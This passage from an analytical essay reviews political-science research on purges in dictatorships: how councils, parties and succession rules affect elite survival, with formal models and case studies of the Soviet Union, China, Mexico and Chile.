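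A purge after a failed coup may help the ruler stay in power. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, propose that leaders can lengthen their tenure by removing known and potential rivals and deterring new ones, and that harsher purges should lengthen it more. Baturo and Olar's findings are partly consistent with this. They found that dismissals were usually associated with a higher risk of the ruler losing office, but not after a failed coup.

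The effect of a purge is difficult to separate from the strength needed to carry it out. A ruler who can jail dozens of officers the day after a coup probably has a loyal police force, which would help him stay in power anyway. Baturo and Olar found that reshuffles were especially closely linked to survival after failed coups, so even then a ruler might do well to move a suspect minister instead of expelling him.

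A failed coup leaves the ruler's colleagues little time to get out, and anyone who tries may look guilty.

### The choice between a coup and a civil war

An expelled ally with armed followers may come back with an army. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) argues that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude ethnic groups from government, even though this can lead to civil war, because of a commitment problem among people who share control of the state. None of them can credibly promise not to seize it, so each builds a personal network in the security forces, which the others see as preparation for a coup.

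The ruler can keep such a partner inside the government and risk a coup, or exclude him and his group and risk a rebellion. Roessler finds that rulers prefer to risk rebellion. An invented example shows why. Suppose that keeping the partner creates a 10 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and that half of these attempts succeed. The ruler then has a 5 per cent risk of losing power. Excluding the partner creates a 20 per cent chance of civil war, but the rebels would win only one war in ten. This reduces the ruler's risk of losing power to 2 per cent, although it makes war much more likely.

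The ruler may still choose wrongly. In April 1989 President Hissène Habré of Chad accused three of his closest allies of plotting against him. His forces captured two, and both died. The third, Idriss Déby, a former army commander, escaped to Sudan, raised a force there and drove Habré from power in December 1990.

Evidence from a wider set of countries supports the idea of a trade-off. Coup-proofing means making a coup harder, for example by purging officers or creating rival armed forces. Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, found that it reduces the risk of coups but significantly increases that of civil conflict. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016), however, argue that purges of senior officers could deter unrest by showing opponents that the regime can identify and remove powerful people.

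Both effects are possible, and which is stronger may depend on whom the ruler removes. A general whose power comes entirely from his post loses most of it when he is dismissed, while one who can recruit soldiers in his home region keeps a good deal of it. That gives the ruler a reason to leave the second general alone or, if he does act, to kill or imprison him instead of letting him go home.

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013) found in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?* that ruling coalitions in Africa were surprisingly broad and that ethnic groups held cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their share of the population, even in the most powerful ministries. This may do little to protect an individual minister, because a ruler can dismiss him and appoint someone else from the same group. The group keeps its post, so its members have less reason to rebel on his behalf.

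### What the records miss

The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* notes that some scholars count a purge only if the victim is jailed or killed, while others include dismissals and demotions. Research on purges can therefore include both a death rate of 0.5 per cent a year and a departure rate of 22 per cent.

Official explanations of purges are often uninformative. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) reports that in January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of the country's highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, for unspecified violations of law and discipline. A researcher can't tell from such a statement whether an officer plotted, took bribes or merely disagreed with his leader. Sudduth's earlier study left out ten countries, including North Korea, because she could not find enough information. If the most secretive regimes purge more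 often, their absence makes purges look rarer than they are.

Even a well-documented case can be put in a misleading category. In 1977 Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire had his foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, arrested, and a court sentenced Nguza to death. Mobutu later spared him and reappointed him foreign minister in 1979. Baturo and Olar's main measure counts this as a reshuffle because Nguza returned to the cabinet. Their results were similar when they counted every such departure as a dismissal, but neither category reflects the death sentence.

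People who resign because they expect a purge are harder to account for. Suppose a ruler intends to purge 20 members out of 100, and eight of them find out and resign first. A researcher using the records will count 12 purges and put the risk at 12 per cent instead of 20. If founders are better informed than newcomers and leave in time more often, the true gap between the two groups is wider than it appears in the data. Purges can also be overcounted, since foreign journalists may describe an ordinary retirement as a purge.

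Better records would still leave much unexplained. Among Goldring and Matthews's 572 members, founding membership accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in who was purged. Two-thirds of the founders were not purged, and almost half of those purged had joined later. Predicting "not purged" for every member would be right in 84 per cent of cases, and knowing who was a founder would not improve on that.

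Together, the studies suggest that founding members with their own following and a strategic post are most at risk, either soon after a coup brings the ruler to power or just after a coup attempt against him fails. No study here has tested all of these conditions at once, so nobody knows whether their effects add up. Much of the remaining variation probably depends on facts outsiders rarely learn, such as who was plotting and whom the ruler suspected.

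## Can councils and parties protect members from the ruler?

Rulers and their allies hide their plans from one another, so each side often acts on suspicion. Boix and Svolik (working paper 2009, journal article 2013) argue that councils, parties and legislatures make a coalition more stable by letting the allies see what the ruler is doing, but only while the allies can still overthrow him. In their model each ally decides alone whether to rebel, whereas in Svolik's own model the allies decide together.

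### When an ally joins a rebellion

An ally who stays loyal receives a share *b* of the benefits of government, provided the ruler survives. A challenger offers him θ to change sides. The rebellion succeeds if more than a fraction ρ* of the allies join it. If it fails, the ruler punishes the rebels, and each loses *r*.

| | Rebellion succeeds | Rebellion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ally rebels | θ | θ − *r* |
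| Ally stays loyal | 0 | *b* |

If every ally knew the offer exactly, the model would often have more than one possible outcome. Suppose *b* and *r* are both 1 and everyone knows the offer is 1.5. An ally who expects the rebellion to succeed should join, because he will get 1.5 instead of nothing. If he expects it to fail, he should stay loyal, because he will get 1 instead of 0.5. Either expectation would come true if all the allies shared it, and the same is true of any offer between 0 and 2.

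Boix and Svolik avoid this problem by assuming that each ally hears a slightly different version of the offer, which is realistic because plotters have to approach people separately and in secret. Each ally then rebels if the offer he hears is above some cut-off, *s\**, and is indifferent between rebelling and staying loyal if it is exactly *s\**.

That ally knows that his version is close to the truth, but not whether the others have heard higher or lower figures. As far as he can tell, the share of allies who will rebel is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If success takes more than 70 per cent of them, he therefore sees a 70 per cent chance of failure, and in general the chance of failure is ρ*. Loyalty is worth ρ\**b* to him on average and rebellion is worth *s\** − ρ\**r*. Setting the two equal gives

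*s\** = ρ\*(*b* + *r*).

When the allies' versions differ very slightly, this is also the level the true offer must exceed for a rebellion to succeed.

When *b* and *r* both equal 1, allies will rebel for any offer above 1 if half of them are enough to win, but the offer must exceed 1.8 if 90 per cent have to join. Fewer challengers can promise that much, so the ruler has less to fear, even though he pays and punishes as before.

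The fraction of the allies' power that a challenger needs grows with the ruler's own power. Suppose it takes 60 per cent of the country's power to hold office. A ruler with 20 per cent needs allies with 40, and people outside the coalition hold the other 40. A challenger who wins over all the outsiders still needs another 20, which is half of what the allies have. If the ruler's own share grows to 38 per cent, he keeps allies with only 22, and the challenger needs 20 of that 22, or about 91 per cent.

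A ruler who stops paying his allies reduces *b* to zero. The offer needed to bring him down then falls from 1 to 0.5 if half the allies can remove him, and from 1.8 to 0.9 if it takes 90 per cent. So a ruler who pays nothing but can be removed only by 90 per cent of his allies is almost as safe as one who pays in full but can be removed by half.

The model assumes that a failed rebel still receives the challenger's offer, minus the punishment, as if the challenger could reward him in exile. This is doubtful, because many real plotters get nothing or die. If a failed rebel also lost the reward, no offer could make it worthwhile to rebel alone. The allies might then all stay loyal because each expected the others to, and the model would no longer have a single cut-off.

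### What a council adds

Because the allies can't tell whether the treasury is empty or the ruler is lying, they have to be ready to rebel whenever he fails to pay. Suppose a crisis empties the treasury in 40 per cent of years and a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds half the time. Even an honest ruler would then face a 20 per cent chance of overthrow every year. If a council regularly reviewed revenue and spending, the allies would know when the treasury was empty and wouldn't need to rebel.

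A council also gives the ruler more reason to be honest. Without one, he may lose power in the next crisis whatever he does, so he has less to lose by stealing now. Let *a* be the share of the benefits that he owes his allies in a good year, π the chance of a good year, and φ the chance that a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds. Boix and Svolik calculate how much he must value next year, as a fraction of this year, to keep his promise:

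- without a council, at least *a* / [*a* + φ(π − *a*)]
- with a council, at least *a* / [*a* + φπ(1 − *a*)]

If he owes the allies 40 per cent and 60 per cent of years are good, the minimum values are:

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Without a council | With a council |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0% | He always cheats | He always cheats |

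A ruler who values next year's payoff at 0.87 of this year's would share with or without a council if a rebellion had a 50 per cent chance of success. If the chance were 20 per cent, he would share only if there were a council. If it were 5 per cent, he would cheat with or without one.

A council can't stop the ruler by itself. His allies learn through it when he cheats, and they will notice if he cancels its meetings, but they still need the power to punish him. The Soviet Politburo's formal rules hardly changed after Stalin's purges, yet he made the main decisions with a few men he chose, often late at night and without minutes.

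The model also gives more reason to expect that allies will be paid than that they will be safe from purges. In the model, a ruler who cheats stops paying all his allies at once, so they all have the same reason to rebel. A purge may hurt only one member, and his colleagues will usually learn of his arrest even without a council. A council would help them more by revealing earlier steps, such as the transfer of a regiment to the ruler's cousin.

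### Legislatures and the length of a ruler's tenure

Boix and Svolik tested two predictions on dictatorships since 1950. The first is that rulers who are strong relative to their allies are less likely to have legislatures. They used the concentration of a country's exports as a proxy for that strength, reasoning that a ruler can more easily control an economy based on one product and so needs fewer allies. With other factors at typical values, a dictator without a legislature had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one each year if exports were highly diversified, and 1 in 28 if the country exported a single product.

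The end of the Cold War had a similar effect. Many dictators lost superpower support, which should have made them more dependent on allies at home. In single-product economies, the yearly chance of a new legislature rose from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent. But oil exports made no significant difference, even though oil is a form of wealth that a ruler can seize without much help.

The second prediction is that rulers with legislatures will stay in office longer. They averaged 8.47 years, compared with 6.06 for rulers without one. After Boix and Svolik allowed for factors such as income, growth and type of regime, a typical ruler with a legislature had about an eighth of the coup risk of one without. Revolts were rarer too, but there were too few to support a firm conclusion.

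Each country's history may explain part of this difference. Rulers who took power in a coup or a civil war tended to close legislatures, and countries that have had one coup are more likely to have another.

More importantly for the members, a ruler who faces little risk of a coup may still purge his allies. Soviet voters elected a new legislature, the Supreme Soviet, in December 1937, in the middle of Stalin's Terror, and no coup followed. A study that looked only at legislatures and coups would not detect the Terror. These tests also did not cover small ruling councils, which matter more to most senior allies than legislatures do.

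*Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2012) examines 108 countries between 1946 and 2002 and allows that a regime's prospects may affect its institutions as well as the reverse. Dictatorships with legislatures were less likely to give way to another dictatorship, while those with parties were more likely to become democracies. The second result may be good news for members, because a new dictator might jail them, but in a democracy an old ruling party can contest elections and its officials may still have careers.

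### Parties that control promotion

A minister who gets his share this year may still fear losing it next year. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a ruler can reassure him by letting a party decide who gets promoted.

Her model starts with an ally who must choose between loyalty and plotting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that control of the state is worth 100. The ally would lose 10 by building a secret organisation with a 40 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler, and another 15 by rebelling. Plotting is then worth 40 − 10 − 15 = 15. If he stays loyal and builds nothing, the ruler has no reason to share anything with him, so loyalty is worth nothing. Bribing him after he has built the organisation doesn't help, because he can keep the money and rebel anyway.

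Now suppose a party gives loyal members an even chance of a career worth 40. Loyalty is worth 20, so the ally stops plotting. This works only if he believes the party controls the posts and will last. If he thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance of both, loyalty is worth 12 and he goes back to plotting.

Magaloni leaves purges out of the model, though she notes that too many of them would destroy the allies' trust in the bargain. The same numbers give an idea of how many is too many. If the ruler purged a quarter of the loyal members before they received their rewards, loyalty would still be worth 15, as much as plotting. A party can therefore keep most members loyal while each of them remains in considerable danger. (The ruler would have to stop sooner if he killed his victims, since they would lose more than their careers.)

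Ambitious senior officials may want the top job, so they need to believe that it will become vacant. Mexico's ruling party replaced the president every six years for almost seven decades, which gave his rivals a reason to wait. Magaloni adds that the ruler has to persuade each of the strongest contenders that he has a reasonable chance of succeeding him. If five contenders each believe that they have a one in three chance, some of them must be overestimating it, because the chances add up to 167 per cent.

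Members are in a stronger position where the ruler allows opposition parties to compete. A minister who falls out with the ruler can leave and run against him, whereas a minister in a one-party state can usually fight back only with violence. A ruler who wants to avoid such a split has to offer his colleagues more. But their regime is also less likely to last than a single-party one, according to Magaloni's survival estimates for 1950 to 2000. She puts the chance of lasting more than ten years at 95 per cent for single-party dictatorships, about 75 per cent for those that allowed other parties, and less than 10 per cent for military dictatorships.

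Her data on yearly changes suggest a smaller gap. In an average year, 95 per cent of single-party dictatorships, 93 per cent of dictatorships that allowed other parties and 90 per cent of military dictatorships kept the same form of government. If those rates were constant, about 60, 50 and 33 per cent would last ten years. About half of the changes from military rule were to party dictatorships, and some of those may have kept many of the same people in power, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

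### Giving power to a possible rival

Nearly all dictatorships have institutions like these, so their presence alone can't explain why some regimes treat their members better than others. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* reports that between 1946 and 2008 autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time and a legislature 85 per cent of the time, and that 93 per cent of autocracies had a constitution. Meng argues that institutions restrain a leader only if they give power to someone who could replace him.

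She compares Tanzania with Guinea. After independence both had a single party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule. But Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and name the vice-president as successor, and its presidents regularly filled powerful posts such as the defence ministry. Guinea under President Ahmed Sékou Touré had neither term limits nor a clear rule of succession. His cabinet had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average.

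Guinea's party and legislature did not protect its leading politicians. In 1976 President Sékou Touré had his justice minister, Diallo Telli, arrested, and Telli's jailers starved him to death the following year. When Touré died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved both the party and the legislature. Tanzania, by contrast, followed its succession rule when President John Magufuli died in March 2021. His vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took office within two days of the announcement of his death. But the rule protected only insiders, and in 2025 her government charged the opposition leader Tundu Lissu with treason.

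Meng's *Accessing the State* uses a model to explain why a ruler would strengthen a possible rival. In the model, a ruler and a powerful ally divide the country's revenue in each of two years. Suppose the revenue is 100 a year, a fight destroys 10 per cent of it, and the winner takes what is left of both years' revenue. If the ally would win a fight now with probability 0.9, fighting is worth 0.9 × 180 = 162 to him.

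The ruler can give the ally at most 100 this year, which is the whole treasury. Next year the ally's chance of winning could be anything from zero to 90 per cent, averaging 45 per cent, so he can expect the ruler to pay him about 40 then. Peace is worth about 140 to him in total, and he fights because he expects to get more by fighting now.

Suppose the ruler offers the ally a post with enough power that his chance of winning next year can't fall below 48 per cent. His average chance of winning rises to 69 per cent and his expected payment next year rises to 62, which is just enough to prevent a fight. The ruler also prefers this deal, because he expects to keep 38 next year, while a fight now would be worth only 18 to him. If the ally's chance of winning now were only 60 per cent, the ruler could satisfy him with about 68 this year, without giving him the post.

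Meng concludes that rulers are most likely to accept limits on their power when they start out weak. An ally should therefore ask for a powerful post while the ruler still needs him, which may be only briefly after victory.

The model assumes that the ruler cannot take the post back in the second year, though real rulers often dismiss ministers. Meng answers that a minister uses his post to build a following, and that other members of the elite learn whom to rally around if the ruler breaks his promises, so dismissing the minister eventually becomes dangerous. But a following takes time to build, and African ministers' risk of dismissal rose until they were entrenched.

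Boix and Svolik put less weight on knowing whom to rally around, arguing that with so much at stake, success depends mainly on who holds power and what each ally stands to gain. A vice-president with no troops would be a good test case. Meng's argument implies that his title still gives other members some protection, while Boix and Svolik's implies very little.

Strong parties are also rarer than the number of ruling parties suggests. *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (Meng 2019) finds that most ruling parties in power between 1946 and 2008 did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader. Even among parties that other researchers had classified as dominant, almost half failed to. A party that collapses when its founder dies or leaves probably did little to restrain him. But survival doesn't show that a party protected its members. The Soviet Communist Party lasted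 for decades after Stalin's Terror, which killed many of its members.

### Do institutions have any effect of their own?

A ruler whose three generals each control a region with their own troops would have to consult them, and might do so through a council. A ruler in a neighbouring country who commands the whole army himself might have no council. The generals would be safer than the second ruler's ministers because they have troops, and they would stay safe even if the council closed. A researcher who compared the two countries might wrongly credit the council with protecting them.

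Thomas Pepinsky, a political scientist who studies South-East Asia, has raised this objection against much of the research on dictatorships. *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013), his review of three prominent books, discusses two lines of theory that treat authoritarian institutions as by-products of deeper political, social or economic relations. In *Institutions, Authoritarianism, and Field Research* (2012), he recalls a colleague asking him for good research on how legislatures affected policy in Malaysia or in Indonesia under its authoritarian New Order. He replied that he knew of none, because legislatures didn't make policy there.

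Boix and Svolik's first test gives this objection some support. If the balance of power affects whether a dictatorship has a legislature, it could also explain why dictatorships with legislatures have fewer coups. Export concentration is too rough a measure of that balance to rule this out.

The best reply is that an institution can have an effect even if the balance of power explains why it exists. In the earlier example, when a rebellion has a 20 per cent chance of success, a ruler who values next year 0.87 times as much as this year will share with the allies if there is a council and cheat them if there isn't. The balance of power is the same in both cases, but the allies know more when there is a council. Even if they have a council only because they were strong enough to insist on one, they would be worse off without it.

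Rules and organisations may also outlast the balance of power that produced them. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers all ruling parties from 1940 to 2015, shows that sitting dictators did not create most of them. An older party may have officials, money and loyal members that a new ruler did not provide and can't easily take away. A sceptic could answer that power comes from these resources and the party is only a name for them. Meng would partly agree, since she holds that institutions work only by changing who has power, but they would disagree about whether giving someone a post can cause that change.

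According to *Political Institutions and Coups in Dictatorships*, most specialists now accept that such institutions make dictatorships more stable. Sudduth, in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*, warns rulers not to rely on them. But both works are about the survival of rulers and regimes. To find out whether institutions protect members, researchers would have to follow the members of many coalitions as their rulers grew stronger, and compare how many were purged where a council met regularly and where it did not. The comparison would be most useful where the threat to the ruler is moderate, because in Boix and Svolik's model a council makes no difference if the ruler would share power without one or if nobody can remove him.

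## Have elites who survived purges made rules against further purges?

Nobody has made that comparison, but several groups of leaders have survived years of killing and then had to decide what to do with the next colleague who lost a power struggle. Fear alone is not enough to produce protective rules. The members of Stalin's Politburo were terrified in 1938, yet they adopted no such rules while Stalin lived.

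### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin's heirs were still in danger when he died in March 1953. The previous October he had denounced Molotov and Mikoyan in front of the Central Committee, and Molotov's wife was in custody. After his death the others feared Beria, who had taken charge of the ordinary and secret police. On 26 June they accused Beria at a meeting of the Presidium, the renamed Politburo, while Marshal Georgy Zhukov and other armed officers waited nearby to arrest him.

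Stalin's successors used his methods to get rid of Beria. A closed court tried him in December under a 1934 procedure that allowed no defence lawyer or appeal, and a general shot him on the day of the verdict. Six of his associates were also shot that day. Mir Jafar Bagirov, the party chief in Azerbaijan and briefly a non-voting member of the Presidium, was shot in 1956. After that, the Soviet state never executed another member or former member of its top leadership.

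No law forbade such executions, but the survivors followed a custom against them. Its first serious test came in June 1957, when seven of the Presidium's eleven full members voted to remove Khrushchev. He replied that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. Military aircraft helped bring its members to Moscow, where they sided with him. The winners had ample grounds to put the losers on trial, since Zhukov told the committee that Stalin, Molotov and Kaganovich had approved the execution of 38,679 people in 1937 and 1938. By Khrushchev's account, Kaganovich telephoned to beg him not to treat the losers as Stalin would have done. Khrushchev sent them to minor jobs. Four months later he dismissed Zhukov, who had saved him, and Zhukov lived in retirement until his death in 1974.

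Khrushchev benefited from the same custom in 1964. He reportedly told Mikoyan that nobody could have dreamed of telling Stalin to retire, and that the end of this fear was his achievement. The custom may have been less secure than he thought, since Vladimir Semichastny, then head of the KGB, later claimed that Leonid Brezhnev had sounded him out about killing Khrushchev. Semichastny had reasons to discredit Brezhnev, so the story is uncertain. The Central Committee also resolved that one man should no longer lead both the party and the government, and none of Khrushchev's successors led both.

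Officials were less keen on rules that threatened their jobs. In 1961 Khrushchev had the party require that at least a quarter of the Central Committee and Presidium be new at each election. The rules also normally limited Presidium members to three terms, with an exception for leaders of recognised authority. His successors dropped these requirements in 1966. They wanted protection from regular turnover as well as from execution. Such turnover might have stopped Brezhnev from staying leader for 18 years.

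Fear gave these men a motive, but they had been at least as afraid under Stalin. By the end of 1953, however, no single leader controlled the party, the army and the police any longer. To keep it that way, the leaders split the KGB from the interior ministry in 1954 and made it seek the party's permission before investigating senior officials. The Central Committee members who settled the dispute in 1957 also knew that Stalin had ordered most of their predecessors shot.

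The custom lasted about 35 years, until the Soviet Union dissolved. Even the leaders who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in the failed coup of August 1991 were imprisoned rather than executed, and the Russian parliament amnestied them in 1994. But the custom was rarely put to a serious test, because nobody came close to overthrowing the party leader between 1964 and 1991.

Ordinary people gained a good deal from the same changes. In September 1953 the government abolished the police board that could sentence people without a court, and in 1956 it repealed the procedure it had used against Beria. The number of prisoners in camps and labour colonies fell from almost 2.5 million at the start of 1953 to under 800,000 three years later. Fear among the elite doesn't fully explain this fall, since Beria himself had proposed the largest amnesty. But a police force that could arrest anyone threatened ministers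 and peasants alike, so limits on it helped both. Citizens who challenged the party were still at risk. In 1962 soldiers in Novocherkassk killed more than 20 people during a protest over food prices, and courts had seven others shot.

### Chinese leaders after Mao

The Chinese leaders who survived Mao had also lived through purges. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, had died in detention in 1969, and Deng Xiaoping had lost his posts twice. Within a month of Mao's death in 1976, his successors arrested his widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies. A court later convicted all four, but none were executed.

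Deng wanted to change how the leadership worked as well as who was in it. In an August speech to the Politburo, *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, Deng (1980) announced that Hua Guofeng would give up the premiership and that Deng and four other veterans would stop serving as vice-premiers. A passage quoted in The Japan Times' *China revisits a contradiction* (2007) attributes the party's past errors partly to individual leaders but more to its "organizational and working systems".

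China Focus' *Xi Jinping’s U-turn to Personalistic Rule* lists the norms that followed: regular five-year terms, a limit of two terms, and retirement at 70, later lowered to 68. Most of these were customs. The 1982 constitution limited the state president to two consecutive terms, but it did not limit the party leader or the chairman of the military commission, who have more power. The New York Review of Books describes the two-term limit for top party posts as tacit and notes that younger leaders still left final decisions to Deng, including the decision to send troops against protesters in 1989.

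According to China Leadership Monitor, senior leaders also had a tacit agreement not to pursue members of the Politburo Standing Committee or the Central Military Commission for corruption. The Standing Committee is the party's innermost group and usually has five to nine members. The agreement did not protect ordinary Politburo members, and the party chiefs of Beijing and Shanghai both went to prison for corruption between 1995 and 2008. It also did not protect leaders who lost political struggles. Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who opposed martial law in 1989, remained under house arrest until he died in 2005.

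China Media Project recalls that the peaceful handovers of power in 2002 and 2012 seemed to show that China had made succession regular. Xi Jinping then dismantled the system in stages. Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law interviewed in The Diplomat's *Carl Minzner on China's Post-Reform Era* (2018), doubts that the leaders of 2012 would have agreed to end term limits and the immunity of the Standing Committee if asked. Without asking them, Xi won support for the conviction of Bo Xilai and an anti-corruption campaign, then brought down Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the Standing Committee who had run the police, and extended the campaign to the army. Each case directly threatened only a few people, and those who helped could hope for promotion. This resembles Svolik's account of a ruler who gains power in small steps.

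Some norms survived longer than others. The Hoover Institution's *The 19th Party Congress* reports that five members of the Standing Committee still retired on schedule in 2017. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two. Jamestown Foundation's *Putting Xi's Imperial Presidency in Perspective* reports a suggestion in Chinese media that the age limit had never applied to a "core" leader, a title Xi received in 2016. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022, when he was 69. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both 67 and so young enough to stay, lost their seats, while General Zhang Youxia kept his at 72.

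Zhang's exemption kept him safe for little more than three years. He is one of four members of the 2022 Politburo whose fall *China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads* (2026) records:

| Member | Post | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman of the military commission | Expelled from the party, October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman of the military commission | Investigated from January 2026, expelled in September |
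| Ma Xingrui | Former party chief of Xinjiang | Investigated from April 2026, expelled in July, indicted in November |
| Chen Jining | Party chief of Shanghai | Under investigation since November 2026 |

That is one in six of the 24 members in about four years, or roughly 4 per cent a year, about twice the average rate in the ruling bodies that Goldring and Matthews studied. The military leadership has lost a far larger share of its members. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* reports that Xi has purged five of the seven people appointed to the military commission in 2022, leaving only himself and Zhang Shengmin, whose background is in enforcing discipline. More than 100 senior officers had gone by February 2026, according to a think-tank count cited in The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers*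 (2026).

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee met in late October 2026 and confirmed 33 expulsions. According to the official count in Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. The party had named 376 people to the two groups in 2022, so about a quarter were absent. The Straits Times attributes many of the absences to purges, though the absences also include people who were ill or had died.

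Corruption may explain some of these cases. Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026) quotes the political scientist Victor Shih on the enormous sums that pass through the military commission for procurement. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst quoted in the same article, thinks Xi is removing Zhang Youxia's followers along with Zhang. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute told The Straits Times that the campaign is meant more to build a disciplined, lasting system than to deal with rivals. But the party accused Zhang of disloyalty and factionalism as well as taking money, and bribery alone can't explain the charges of disloyalty and factionalism.

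A colleague would struggle to learn from the list of victims how to stay safe. Zhang's father had fought beside Xi's father. Joseph Torigian, a historian quoted in KPBS's *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), notes that the victims looked on paper like people Xi would value, and that the reasons for each fall are easy to think of only afterwards.

So far, China's leaders have kept the custom of not killing one another. Since Mao's death, the state has not executed anyone who had sat on the Politburo. In May 2026 a military court gave two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, death sentences with a two-year reprieve. *China's 2 ex-defense chiefs given suspended death sentence over graft* (Gokce, 2026) reports that these will become life imprisonment without parole. It is hard to say whether a rule still restrains Xi or whether he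 has no need to kill people who can no longer harm him.

A balance of power probably explains the rise and fall of these norms better than fear does. Deng ruled beside other veterans, such as Chen Yun, who had followers and prestige of their own. By 2012 most of that generation had died, and the retired leaders who stood to lose from Xi's changes did not unite to stop him. Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* instead argues that parties organised on Lenin's model tend towards one-man rule because they are hierarchical and built for mobilisation. That may be true, but it would not explain why the norms lasted through two successions.

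Ordinary Chinese people gained from the end of Mao's mass campaigns, in which many of the new leaders had also suffered, but gained very little from age limits or the immunity of a few top leaders. The leaders who had agreed not to jail one another for corruption also had soldiers kill hundreds of protesters, perhaps many more, in Beijing in June 1989.

### Mexico's single presidential term

Mexico's revolutionaries banned one-man rule long before they obeyed the ban. They rose in 1910 against Porfirio Díaz, who had been re-elected repeatedly, and their 1917 constitution barred presidents from serving twice. Members of the winning side then killed one another during the 1920s. President Venustiano Carranza died in 1920 while fleeing a revolt by his own generals, and gunmen killed Pancho Villa in 1923. Later that year, a large part of the army joined a revolt over who should be the next president,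 and the government shot many of the defeated officers.

In 1927 supporters of Álvaro Obregón, a former president and the most successful of the generals, had the constitution changed so that he could run again. Two other generals, Francisco Serrano and Arnulfo Gómez, ran against him and prepared to rebel. That October, soldiers captured Serrano and killed him and 13 companions beside a road. They shot Gómez a month later. Obregón won the July 1928 election unopposed, and a Catholic militant assassinated him 16 days later.

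Obregón's death left no one strong enough to replace him. The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, might have tried to stay on, but many of Obregón's followers suspected him of the murder and had troops of their own. Calles announced that the age of strongmen was over and asked the leading generals not to seek the presidency. In March 1929 he founded a party to bring the regional bosses together and settle nominations among them. One group of generals revolted around the same time and lost. In 1933 the party restored the ban on re-election, this time with no exception for a president who had sat out a term.

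The ban survived the party's loss of the presidency in 2000 and is still in force. All fifteen presidents who governed between 1934 and 2024 left office on time. Calles tested the ban early by continuing to direct his successors from behind the scenes. In 1936 President Lázaro Cárdenas had him put on a plane to the United States. A decade earlier, Calles would probably have faced a firing squad. He returned in 1941 and later died of natural causes.

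A fixed term works well as a protective rule partly because it is easy to check. A president's allies may argue about whether a new guard regiment is meant to be used against them, but they can all see on the same day whether he has left office. The rule also gives ambitious politicians a reason to wait. Suppose a politician has a 15 per cent chance of winning the nomination at each succession and expects to live through three. His chance of becoming president at some point is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. He would do better to wait than to start a revolt with a 30 per cent chance of success, especially as politicians who lost a nomination usually kept their careers, while those who lost a revolt often died.

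The same words in the constitution failed in 1927 and held after 1934. In 1927 Obregón was strong enough to get them changed, but after his death each faction needed the others and could bargain with them through a party. By the 1940s the party also controlled careers that ambitious people did not want to lose. Neither the text nor fear can explain the difference, since the text was the same and Mexican politicians already had plenty to be afraid of in 1927.

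Insiders got most of the benefit. The president had enormous power for six years and usually chose his successor. The party manipulated elections for decades, and in October 1968 soldiers fired on student protesters in Mexico City, killing dozens or perhaps hundreds. Citizens gained something too: an end to the generals' revolts, which had killed thousands in the 1920s, and a guarantee that no president would last more than six years.

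### Chile's junta and its own constitution

The men who overthrew Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973 made rules for sharing power, though they had not survived a purge. They feared that one of them would dominate the others, because the army, which Augusto Pinochet commanded, was much larger than the navy, the air force or the national police. According to Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, the junta soon demanded rules to regulate power among the services. During 1974 and 1975 its members gave Pinochet the presidency and most executive power, but the junta as a whole kept the power to make laws, and all four members had to agree to every law.

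This conflicts with Goldring and Matthews's account, in which Pinochet made his colleagues accept majority voting. Barros has the better evidence, since he worked from verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings, which a retired officer lent him. He began his research believing that Pinochet ruled alone, but changed his mind after reading the minutes.

The unanimity requirement protected each service from the others much better than it protected the service's commander. In July 1978 Pinochet, the navy's José Toribio Merino and the police chief César Mendoza declared that the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, could no longer serve. Most of the air force's generals left with him, but the air force kept its seat and its veto, which passed to Fernando Matthei.

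Pinochet also tried to take both executive and legislative power for himself. According to Barros, the navy and air force defeated these attempts, and the 1980 constitution was the compromise that ended the conflict. Because it left the junta's structure unchanged, outsiders thought its only purpose was to keep Pinochet in office. It gave him eight more years and required a plebiscite at the end of that term on a candidate chosen by the commanders. It also created a Constitutional Tribunal, and the junta could amend the constitution only if every service agreed.

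The junta had appointed or influenced the choice of most of the tribunal's judges, so few people expected much of it. But in 1985 the judges reviewed a draft law that would have let the plebiscite go ahead without the independent electoral court described in the constitution, and ruled that the court must be in place to supervise the vote. Later rulings strengthened the law on voter registration and parties and made the result harder to rig.

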